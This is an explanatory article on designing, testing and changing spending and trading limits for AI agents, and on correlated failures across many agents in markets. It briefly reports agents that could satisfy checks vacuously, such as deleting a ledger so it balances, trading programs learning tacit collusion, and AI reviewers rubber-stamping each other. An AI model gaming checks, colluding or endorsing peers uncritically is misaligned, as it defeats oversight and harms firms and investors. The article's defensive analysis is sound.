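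Senior managers of the business units chose many of Merrill Lynch's thresholds, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. One unit used a single range of 5 million to 25 million shares for most of its orders, which was too high for thinly traded stocks. Reed Smith's *fca multi firm review of algorithmic trading controls* reports that the stronger firms in the FCA's 2025 review set separate limits for each type of algorithm and asset class.

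A wrong unit can also disable a cap. Suppose a developer enters a $5,000 cap as 500,000, thinking the gateway counts in cents. If the gateway counts in dollars, a $90,000 payment will pass. A similar error affected the lending protocol Moonwell in February 2026, though it involved a price rather than a cap. Protos reports that an update written partly by AI used a token's exchange rate against ether as its dollar price. The protocol then valued the token at $1.12 instead of about $2,200, which led to liquidations and left $1.8 million of bad debt.

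A firm can store the unit with the number, as Zhu and Wang propose, and can also show whoever approves a limit how it compares with normal use. A limit of 500,000 looks plausible on a form until the approver sees that it is 56 times the largest payment this year.

### Stale limits

A limit can also become wrong even if nobody changes it. A cap of 10,000 shares allows a $500,000 order when the share price is $50, but a $2 million order once the price rises to $200.

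Aave's price caps drifted further above the tokens' exchange rates because the caps were allowed to grow faster than the tokens did. In April 2026, LlamaRisk listed 21 caps that needed new reference rates, as the existing rates were between 118 and 810 days old. The loosest caps were for sUSDe, a token that earns a yield on a dollar-linked coin. They allowed growth of 50 percent a year, and after 458 days they stood 52.31 percent above the current exchange rate.

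If an attacker had pushed the reported rate up to that cap, Aave would have valued $100 of sUSDe at about $152. Under LlamaRisk's worst-case assumption that debt can reach 94 percent of the collateral's value, the attacker could have borrowed about $143 and abandoned the $100 of collateral. LlamaRisk proposed lowering the growth allowance to 11.17 percent and replacing all 21 reference rates. Each new rate was the token's actual rate on the new reference date, which avoids the mismatch that caused the March liquidations.

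Because of this neglect, the caps gave less protection each month, and the eventual correction became so large that it exceeded the step limit.

A firm can give every limit an end date, like the one on the invoice agent's year-end increase, or set an alert for when a limit is too far above normal use. Automatic adjustment is riskier. If a cap is always three times the previous month's average payment, a fault that inflates payments by 10 percent a month will raise the cap at the same rate, and both will triple within a year.

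### Limits that nothing enforces

Knight had a $2 million account limit, but the software that sent orders never checked them against it. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe the same kind of fault in their own non-financial software. That software lets an AI agent retry a task until a separate check accepts the result or a limit ends the run.

Each of the 69 tasks in their catalogue had a declared maximum running time. The software displayed this limit before the run and recorded it afterwards, but checked it only between attempts, so it could not stop an attempt already under way. One task with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300, until an unrelated default setting ended it.

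The lack of enforcement had also hidden time limits that were too short. In 65 of the tasks, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts. The developers' demonstration program needed only 0.4 seconds per attempt, so every test passed. Real AI agents took a median of 48.3 seconds per attempt, so the limit left them time for about one.

Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the time limit to 90 seconds for each permitted attempt, plus a small reserve, based on the 75th percentile of the measured times, 72.5 seconds. The slowest attempt had taken 270.6 seconds, but the agent would have run out of attempts before reaching a limit based on that figure.

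Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend asking of every limit, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" For the invoice agent's $5,000 cap, a developer would copy the gateway, leave the cap in the settings but remove the code that compares payments with it, and run all the tests. If every test still passed, the firm would know its tests could not detect a cap that had stopped working. When the researchers removed their own new time check, a task with a two-second limit ran for 60.1 seconds and the test failed, as it should.

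The deletion test cannot show that $5,000 is a sensible cap or that the agent has no other way to pay. The paper is also a report by developers on their own product, and nobody lost money from the fault it describes. It does not show how common unenforced limits are in financial firms, but the test takes little enough effort to be worth running anyway.

### Correct limits that block the wrong action

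A limit can have the right value and still cause a loss by blocking an action that would have reduced risk. Suppose a firm owns $1 million of shares and has sold futures to protect itself against a fall in the market. When the market rises by 4 percent, the shares gain about $40,000 and the futures lose about the same, so the firm is no worse off. But its broker issues a *margin call*, demanding $40,000 in cash by noon to cover the loss on the futures.

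The firm caps outgoing transfers at $25,000 a day, so the gateway holds the payment. Nobody approves it in time, and the broker closes the futures position. If the market then falls back, the firm loses about $40,000 on its shares with nothing to offset the loss.

Raising the general cap to $40,000 would let a faulty agent send that much to anyone. A better solution is a separate allowance for margin payments that can go only to the firm's own account at the broker. A fault could still send too much, but the excess would still be in the firm's account.

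A cap on order size that suits ordinary purchases may be too low for selling a large holding in a falling market. The firm can allow larger orders for closing positions, as long as no order exceeds the holding shown in the broker's records. Without that check, a program closing a position of 1,000 shares could sell 10,000 by mistake and leave the firm owing 9,000.

Another approach, from *Bounded Loops*, is to reserve part of a limit for an orderly finish. When an agent's time is nearly up, the software stops the main work and has the agent use the remaining time to write down what it has done. A trading program with a daily gross cap of $25,000 could likewise stop opening positions at $20,000 and keep the last $5,000 for completing hedges.

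The 3 percent step limit on Aave was also reasonable, but it delayed a needed correction. Two full steps would raise the value from 1.1572 to only 1.2277, so the program needed three updates, over at least six days, to reach 1.2282.

### A test programme

The tests below are for the invoice agent, whose gateway holds payments above $5,000 to one supplier and above $25,000 in total in any 24 hours. Testers should run them on a copy of the gateway that pays into a dummy account. The suppliers in the tests are on the approved list and have sent invoices of this size before.

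| Test | What the tester does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the supplier cap | Submits $4,999.99, $5,000.00 and $5,000.01, each to a different supplier | The first two go out; the third waits for approval |
| Edge of the rolling cap | Pays $25,000 in total, then submits one cent more just before and just after the first payment leaves the 24-hour count | The first cent waits; the second goes out once the finance director has lifted the hold |
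| Simultaneous requests | Pays $20,000, then submits ten $5,000 payments to ten suppliers at the same moment | One goes out |
| Wrong units and odd values | Submits 4,000 British pounds, 4,000 with no currency, and −$50,000 | Gateway refuses all three |
| Missing records | Deletes the purchase order before submitting its invoice | Gateway refuses |
| Loss of the limit service | Disconnects the service before a payment, and again after it has reserved the money | No unchecked payment goes out, and the reserved money stays reserved until its status is known |
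| Past incidents | Recreates Citigroup's missing price, Bithumb's wrong unit and Knight's repeated orders | Each error stops at the amount the firm calculated in advance |
| Deleted enforcement | Removes one check at a time | At least one test fails each time |

A limit's exact boundary matters because programmers easily confuse "less than" with "less than or equal to." In *Bounded Loops*, the reserve had to be less than half of the time limit, but the code allowed exactly half. A test passed anyway because its writer had taken the expected answer from the code instead of the rule. A reviewer who tried values one by one found that the code broke the rule for 90 of the first 180 possible limits.

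The missing-record test guards against checks that pass because they have nothing to examine. Bhardwaj and colleagues found many such checks in their catalogue. For example, an empty ledger balances, so an agent could delete the books to satisfy a rule that they must balance.

A test in which the gateway blocks a payment also needs a matching payment that succeeds. Otherwise, a broken connection to the dummy account would look like a working limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues accepted results from one of their experiments only after one run had finished normally and another had hit its limit. The tests also have to cover every server that can send payments, because a fault like Knight's may exist on only one of them.

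Replaying past incidents is useful but can create false confidence. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired 47 faulty checks on agents' work, none of 209 deliberately damaged files got past the repaired checks. They then damaged files in a new way, keeping the headings and structure but removing the content, and 14 of 60 got through. The earlier perfect score showed mainly that the developers had fixed the faults their tests could find. A firm should keep adding new kinds of error to its tests, preferably invented by people who did not build the limits.

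Each proposed change to a limit also needs a test. The firm can run the last three months of payments through the new setting and count how many genuine ones that setting would have held. For automated changes, LlamaRisk recommends asking what would happen if the program made the most extreme update its constraints allow. On Aave, that would have meant testing different combinations of the reference rate and date, because each was within its own rules.

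### Limits on changing limits

A mistaken change to a cap can expose a firm to every later error, so changes to caps should have limits too. The firm can restrict the size of each change, delay when it takes effect, and require a second person's approval.

Suppose the invoice agent's $5,000 cap may rise by no more than 20 percent a week. If someone types $50,000, the gateway rejects the change. A genuine increase to $8,000 has to go to $6,000 now, $7,200 next week and $8,000 the week after. But at 20 percent a week, the cap could still double in four weeks. A yearly maximum or a periodic review would catch that.

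A delay gives other people time to object. LlamaRisk noticed the Aave liquidations within minutes but had no chance to examine the update beforehand. If the update had been public for an hour before it took effect, LlamaRisk or anyone else could have compared the new cap with the current exchange rate.

A second person who reviews a change should work out its effect separately, because approving the same number on the same screen adds little. LlamaRisk asked for the power to co-sign updates on Aave. This would give it more influence over a protocol that partly funds it, but its argument for an independent check applies no matter who does the checking.

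All of these controls can do harm in an emergency. If a margin call is due at noon and the payment exceeds the cap, a cap that cannot rise until tomorrow will block it. The finance director and risk manager can approve that one payment to that one account without changing the cap. The exception ends when the payment goes out, and the normal cap still applies to everything else.

A firm needs a separate procedure for returning to normal after an emergency. Chaos Labs responded to the Aave error by cutting the cap on wstETH borrowing to 1 in each of the two affected markets. Four days after the incident, ACI and Chaos Labs' *Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* (2026) proposed restoring the previous caps of 180,000 and 70,000. If a rule had allowed each cap to no more than double each day, getting from 1 back to 180,000 would have taken 18 days. A firm should be able to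 restore the last tested value in one step, with a second person's approval.

Tightening a limit can also cause harm. Cutting a spending cap usually only delays payments, but lowering Aave's price cap caused borrowers to lose collateral. Aave's step rule restricted increases in the reference rate, which was only one input to the cap. Under the growth allowance assumed earlier, the old cap must have been at least about 1.27, so the update lowered it by at least about 6 percent. A 3 percent limit on changes to the cap itself, in either direction, would have rejected the update.

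Chaos Labs plans to reject any update that would put the cap below the current exchange rate plus a margin for expected growth, and to have people step in when a correction would take too many automatic steps. But it argues against a rule that would pause liquidations whenever the accepted rate fell unexpectedly. If an attacker has inflated the reported rate, the cap has to sit below that rate to work. The planned check on updates has a similar weakness, since it would reject a correct cap as too low if someone updated it during an attack. A person would then have to decide whether to trust the cap or the reported rate.

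### Do limits only move the error elsewhere?

One objection to structural limits is that people can mistype a cap just as they can mistype a payment. The Aave case strengthens this objection, because the borrowers would have kept their collateral that day without the price cap.

How a limit can go wrong depends on what it does. If it can only refuse or hold payments, a wrong payment goes out only when the limit also fails. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 payments a day, one in 10,000 is far too large, and its cap fails to stop 5 percent of those. The cap then reduces the oversized payments that go out from about one every 10 days to about one every 200 days. Merrill Lynch's ineffective limits did not create the erroneous orders. They left the firm roughly where it would have been without limits, except that people may have relied on them.

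This calculation assumes that the two errors are unrelated. They often have a common cause, such as one team's misunderstanding or one broken price feed, and then the cap fails when the firm needs it. A limit that refuses transactions can also cause a loss by blocking a hedge or a margin payment, as in the example above.

Aave's cap replaced the market rate with a different number instead of just rejecting it, and other software acted on that number. A mistake in this kind of limit can cause a loss even when everything else is working, so the limit needs as much testing as the price feed it corrects.

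A limit is most valuable when it is much easier to get right than the system it constrains. A $5,000 payment cap is easier to test than the agent that reads the invoices, which can go wrong in more ways than anyone could list. The cap compares two numbers, so a tester can cover its important cases in a few minutes, and a clerk can say what it should do with any payment without running software.

This advantage shrinks as a limit becomes more complex. A rule with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations to check. A limit on the likely loss from a portfolio of options needs a model of how prices move, and that model may be as complicated as the trading program and wrong in the same way. Aave's formula fits on one line, but setting it correctly depended on three numbers, a step rule for one of them, and a program whose code LlamaRisk could not inspect.

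Some risks need a complicated limit, such as one based on a model of likely losses. The firm can then add a simple limit as a backup, such as a maximum number of option contracts. The simple limit has to be loose enough to allow ordinary trading, so it will miss smaller errors, but it will still work if the model is wrong.

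## Can many agents within their limits still fail together?

A cap on one agent, or on one firm's group of agents, doesn't limit what other firms' agents do at the same time. Suppose 1,000 firms each run one trading agent, and each agent may trade up to $25,000 in any 24 hours. If all 1,000 decide to sell the same company's shares, they can sell $25 million in a day without any agent exceeding its cap.

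The direction of the trades matters as much as the total. If 500 agents sold and 500 bought, most of the orders would cancel out and the price would barely move. When all 1,000 sell, the price falls, and people the caps don't cover lose money too. If the company is worth $1 billion, a 2 percent fall costs its shareholders, including those who have never used an agent, $20 million in total.

Agents can end up selling together because the same fault reaches all of them at once, or because a fault in one agent spreads to others.

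### Shared causes

Agents at different firms may run on the same model, read the same data feed or receive the same update. Aldridge and Krawciw give the example of a hedge fund whose trading signal depends on a language model licensed from a supplier. If the supplier changes the model, the fund's returns can shift without triggering an alert, because nothing in the system is broken. The supplier's other customers may get the same change on the same day.

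Firms can make similar trades without sharing a supplier. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that competitors may train similar models on the same public news in pursuit of similar goals. A fund's risk then depends partly on decisions at firms it cannot observe. The false Associated Press tweet of 2013 caused losses this way because many separate systems read the same headline.

Agents may also learn to act together when nothing has gone wrong. Aldridge and Krawciw cite work by Dou and colleagues on trading programs that learn from the profits of their past trades. In one study, the programs kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating or being told to cooperate. In another, they sometimes learned to ride price bubbles together, which destabilized the market. When they failed to coordinate, their trading steadied it. These results come from theory and simulation. If real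 agents behaved the same way, a firm that reviewed its own agent's instructions would find nothing wrong.

### Faults that spread

One agent's output is often another agent's input. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), an opinion article, examines a proposal for about fifty AI agents to manage an investment portfolio by researching markets, criticizing one another's work and voting. If one agent misreads the investment policy, the agents after it may accept the misreading as fact, so that they all share the error by the time they vote.

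Adding more reviewers may not help. The article cites studies in which AI reviewers tended to endorse other agents' work, particularly when they ran on the same model. Extra reviewers made the agents agree faster but did not make their conclusions more accurate. This research covers AI agents in general and does not show how often such errors occur at investment firms.

Prices can carry a fault between firms that have no connection. Suppose a fund invests $100 million of its own money and $400 million of borrowed money in shares. Its lender allows it to hold shares worth up to five times its own money. If the shares fall by 4 percent, the fund loses $20 million, leaving it with $480 million of shares and $80 million of its own money, a ratio of six to one. To return to five to one, it has to sell $80 million of shares.

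A $20 million loss has therefore forced an $80 million sale. That sale lowers the price further, which may push other funds holding the same shares past their own limits. Ten identical funds would have to sell $800 million between them, even if none had made a mistake.

### August 2007 and May 2010

Something similar seems to have happened in the week of 6 August 2007 to quantitative funds, which use computer models to choose investments. Many ran *long/short* strategies, buying shares they expected to do well and selling borrowed shares they expected to do badly. Several suffered large losses within days of each other, although their managers worked independently.

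Khandani and Lo (2007) examined hedge fund data and simulated a typical long/short strategy through that week. They concluded that at least one large fund had probably closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to meet a margin call. That would have meant selling the shares it owned and buying back the ones it had borrowed and sold, which hurt any fund with similar positions. The first losses then triggered other funds' rules for cutting losses and repaying debt, which caused further losses on 9 August. The strategies recovered sharply the next day.

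The recovery suggests that forced trades, rather than bad news about the companies, had moved the prices. But Khandani and Lo inferred the initial sale from the pattern of losses, so it remains a hypothesis. Aldridge and Krawciw consider the episode the closest precedent for crowding among AI agents, because the losses spread through prices without any formal link between the funds.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) studied transaction records for futures on the S&P 500 share index from that day and the three days before. A large automated program was selling the futures rapidly. The most active high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within a very short time, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell.

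Those traders' programs were therefore behaving as usual during a market crisis. A monitor that looked for changes in their behavior would have detected little. However, the study covers only one event and cannot show how far prices would have fallen if these traders had behaved differently.

Aldridge and Krawciw also tested crowding in a simulation of two agents in calm and stressed markets, using only synthetic data. Under the chosen settings, crowding raised the risk of a joint *drawdown*, a fall in value that affects both agents, from 39.2 percent to 79.3 percent. These figures do not estimate the risk for real funds, and a simulation of two agents is weak evidence about a market with hundreds.

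### Why adding agents does not dilute a shared fault

Investors usually reduce risk by spreading money across many investments, because separate investments rarely lose money at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this protection fails for a fleet of agents built on one *foundation model*, a general-purpose AI model that many products use. A fault in the model keeps worst-case losses above a minimum, however many agents the fleet contains.

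In a simplified case, each agent has a 1 percent chance per day of a fault that costs its full $25,000. The table below lists the average loss per agent on the worst 1 percent of days. The faults are unrelated in the middle column, while in the last column one fault in the shared model hits every agent on the same day.

| Number of agents | Unrelated faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
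| 10 | about $3,600 | $25,000 |
| 100 | about $1,100 | $25,000 |
| 1,000 | about $480 | $25,000 |

The average loss is $250 per agent per day in both columns. But 1,000 agents with unrelated faults lose around $250,000 on a typical day, which their owners can plan for. With a shared fault, they lose nothing on most days and $25 million about once every 100 days.

A shared fault may reach only some of the agents, or occur less often. Let *L* be the loss per affected agent, *s* the share of agents affected, and *p* the probability of the fault on any day. Then

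*average loss per agent on the worst 1 percent of days ≥ s × L × min(1, p / 0.01)*

The number of agents does not appear in this formula. If a fault with a 1 percent daily probability affects 40 percent of the agents, the minimum is $10,000 per agent in a fleet of any size.

This version assumes that each new agent brings its own $25,000 and that the fault hits the same share of agents as the fleet grows. If the agents instead split a fixed $1 million, adding agents would reduce the loss per agent, but a shared fault could still cost the full $1 million. Nagaraj and Lee's own model is more general, and they say the main unsolved problem is fitting it to data from real systems.

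They similarly find that adding monitors cannot reduce the rate of missed faults below a certain minimum. This is a reason to be wary of using ten copies of one AI model to watch the other agents.

### When contagion dies out

A fault that spreads from agent to agent behaves differently, because it can die out by itself. Whether it does depends on how many other agents each faulty agent affects on average:

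*R = agents that receive its output × chance that each one accepts the error*

If R is below 1, each round of errors tends to be smaller than the last. Suppose each agent sends its output to five others, and each recipient has a 12 percent chance of accepting an error. R is then 0.6, and an error that starts in one agent reaches 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents on average, including the first.

If each agent sends its output to ten others, R doubles to 1.2. Most faults still die out early, but about a third keep growing. In a fleet of 1,000 agents with random connections, one that keeps growing typically reaches about 310 of them. At $25,000 per agent, that costs nearly $8 million.

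Nagaraj and Lee analyze this threshold for a whole network of agents and find that the network's design determines whether contagion can spread widely. A firm can separate its agents into groups or use different models so that the same fault doesn't affect them all. But these measures control only the spread. If every agent already has the fault, dividing them into groups won't reduce the loss unless it also removes whatever they share.

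The calculation above assumes that the chance of accepting an error stays the same. It may rise in a crisis, when agents have less time or less reliable information. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that copy one another. Suppose bad news by itself would make 10 percent of agents sell, and every ten percentage points of selling leads another five percent of agents to sell. The total settles at 20 percent. With the same news, if every ten points leads another eight percent to sell, the total settles at 50 percent.

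Separating agents' computer systems may not prevent this kind of spread, because an agent with no access to another's files can still persuade it with a message or a published forecast. Nagaraj and Lee find that technical separation does not contain an outbreak if persuasion alone is contagious enough.

### Caps shared between firms

A shared cap is the most direct way to limit agents' total trading. One firm can apply it to all its own agents at a gateway, but separate firms have no common gateway. They would need a broker, an exchange or a model supplier to count every agent's trades, and that company would learn a great deal about its customers' business.

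The cap would also need a rule for whose trades to stop. With a combined limit of $10 million a day, the first 400 agents to sell their full $25,000 would use it up, and the other 600 could not sell. An agent that expected this would have a reason to sell early. The cap would also block agents with a good reason to sell, such as one raising money for a customer's house purchase.

Dividing the total among the agents in advance avoids the race. Each of the 1,000 agents could have a cap of $10,000, which again limits the total to $10 million. But that cap would be too low for many agents on an ordinary day, and the total would grow again as more agents joined.

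### Separation and different models

Separation is easier to arrange because each firm or supplier can do it alone. If a supplier divides its 1,000 agents into 20 groups of 50 with no connections between groups, a fault that starts in one agent can affect at most 50 agents and cost at most $1.25 million in a day.

Updates also need to be spread over time. A supplier can give a new model version to ten agents first and wait a day before giving it to more. If the update is faulty, those ten agents can lose at most $250,000 before other agents receive it. The delay helps only if the fault appears during that day. A fault that appears only when markets fall sharply could go undetected through every stage of the rollout.

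Using different models reduces the size of a shared failure but makes failures more frequent. Suppose the 1,000 agents are split evenly among four models, and each model independently has a 1 percent chance of failing on any day. One failure costs $6.25 million instead of $25 million, but some model fails about once every 25 days instead of once every 100. The average loss stays at $250,000 a day, but the average loss on the worst 1 percent of days falls from $25 million to about $6.6 million.

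That is a good tradeoff if the firms can survive a loss of $6 million but not one of $25 million. It fails if the four models only appear to be different. Models from competing suppliers may have been trained on much the same text, and agents on all four may use the same price feed. A firm that wants real variety has to check what its models and data have in common, and suppliers may not disclose this.

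Variety also makes agents a less attractive target. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attack on a shared model can make more money as more agents use the model, while the cost of the attack stays the same. An attack that costs $2 million to develop would lose money if it could steal $25,000 from each of 50 agents, but it could bring in $25 million from 1,000 agents.

Individual firms have too little reason to pay for these protections. If separating an agent costs a firm $40,000 and saves it $25,000 in expected losses, the firm will probably decline, even if the change would save other firms $100,000. Nagaraj and Lee show that firms underinvest more when their failure can do more harm to others, and they see this as an argument for regulation. They recommend limiting shared dependence on any single foundation model before a problem occurs.

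### Halting the market

A market-wide circuit breaker can pause trading even if nobody knows which agents share a model. Suppose faulty agents push a price down by 1 percent every five minutes, and the exchange pauses trading after a fall of 5 percent. The pause begins after 25 minutes. It cannot undo the fall, but it gives firms time to find the fault and stop their agents. If they don't, the selling can resume when the market reopens.

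Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) warned in *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could make prices more volatile in a crisis. She asked whether markets need controls like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown."

Breeden's speech is more tentative than its description in Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. She presented market-wide controls as one question that simulations could help answer, along with whether markets can absorb agents' trading and whether firms could build public policy goals into their agents' objectives. She did not announce a rule or propose a threshold.

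The Bank is experimenting with such simulations together with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In Project Logos, they observe language-model agents in a simulated market to learn which design features lead to herding. Breeden reported no results.

She also said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, although this could change quickly. The risk of AI agents causing a market collapse by themselves therefore still lies largely in the future. But Computer Weekly reports that a parliamentary committee had already criticized the Bank and the FCA in January for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI; the two regulators agreed in April to take further steps.

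A halt limited to faulty AI models would be harder to operate than an ordinary circuit breaker because someone would have to identify the faulty agents while prices were falling. Stopping every agent on a suspect model could also remove buyers. If 300 agents were selling because of a fault and another 300 on the same model were buying at the lower price, stopping all 600 could make conditions worse for the remaining sellers.

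Halting everything avoids this problem but stops justified selling along with errors. If a company announces that it has lost its largest customer, its share price should fall. A halt only delays the fall, and in the meantime a firm may need cash for a margin call in a market that is still open.

Nagaraj and Lee extend their argument about irreversible losses to circuit breakers and other controls that act while a system is running. They prove that none of these controls changes the probability of an eventual irreversible disaster, but the proof again assumes that the controls cannot affect how often the irreversible event occurs. This assumption is often too pessimistic for trading, because a halt prevents every trade that would have taken place during the pause.

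### Will traders rush to sell before a halt?

Traders who expect a trading halt may sell early because they won't be able to sell during it. If trading stops after a 10 percent fall and the price is already down 9 percent, a fund that needs cash by the end of the day has a strong reason to sell immediately. Its sale brings the fall closer to 10 percent, which gives the next fund more reason to sell. The halt could then happen on a day when prices would otherwise have steadied.

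AI agents might make this worse because they can continuously track how close the market is to the threshold and act within moments. Breeden's speech does not discuss the problem. The argument is plausible, but how much it matters depends on how many traders need to sell that day and how long they expect the halt to last. A fund that can wait out a 15-minute halt has little reason to accept a bad price to avoid it.

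Keeping the threshold secret would leave agents with no known point to sell ahead of, but firms could no longer plan for a halt. Slowing trading gradually as prices fall might work better, since there would be no single cutoff to sell ahead of. It would be sensible to compare these designs in the simulations Breeden described before anyone tries them in a real market.

### When limits force firms to sell

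Limits can also cause the joint failure they are supposed to prevent. A rule that makes a fund sell after a loss, or keep its borrowing below a fixed ratio, can force many funds to sell at once, as Khandani and Lo inferred from the losses of 2007. A cap that blocks a payment or a purchase does not force anyone to trade.

Giving firms different thresholds helps only if the gaps are wide enough. Suppose ten firms each sell their holdings when the price has fallen by a set amount, and each firm's sale lowers the price by another percentage point. If all ten sell at a 5 percent fall, the price ends up down 15 percent. If their thresholds are 5, 6, 7 percent and so on, the result is the same, because each sale triggers the next. With thresholds of 5, 7, 9 percent and so on, the first sale brings the fall to only 6 percent, so no other firm sells.

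Firms cannot easily arrange such gaps themselves, since they don't know one another's thresholds or how much each sale will move the price. A regulator that collected this information could look for clusters of thresholds and encourage firms to hold or escalate new trades at a limit instead of selling automatically. That would slow the chain of sales, but a lender may still demand repayment immediately.

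Even a cap that only blocks trades can affect prices. If most of the agents that normally buy when shares become cheap reach their daily caps by noon, few buyers may be left to support prices in the afternoon, although the caps kept each agent from overspending.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out 12 practices for financial institutions. They include matching human oversight to an AI system's risk and autonomy, and considering the risk of depending on too few suppliers. The practices are not binding, and the FSB describes them as a menu, not an international standard.

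The draft warned that risks from AI agents can "materialise at great speed," according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). It proposed limits on what agents can do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds.

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents after receiving comments on the draft. The FSB now recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, and it considers more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses.

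The FSB also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees." As quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final report says that agents "do not reason like humans" and that their actions can change when they get new tools or prompts. A firm may therefore need to review an agent's approved limits again after an update.

These practices would help prevent many errors inside a firm, but they are a weak defense against a joint failure. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents asks its own firm for permission to sell $24,000 of the same shares. Each approver sees one ordinary sale with a plausible reason, and approves it. No firm can see that the sales total $24 million.

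Breeden is also more doubtful about human approval in general. She said that relying on a person to check every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic." The FSB's risk-based triggers would partly address this because people would review only some actions, but approvers still could not see what other firms' agents are doing.

Breeden asked authorities to treat disruption at several firms at once as more likely, and to improve how they test for it and coordinate a response. Her examples were mainly cyberattacks and faulty software, such as the CrowdStrike update that disrupted many organizations in 2024. She raised the possibility of requiring key firms to keep completely separate backup systems, or of letting one institution take over another's basic functions during an outage. A backup would help with a faulty update only if it had not received the same update.

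The FSB plans to monitor developments and update the practices in its guidance as necessary, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).
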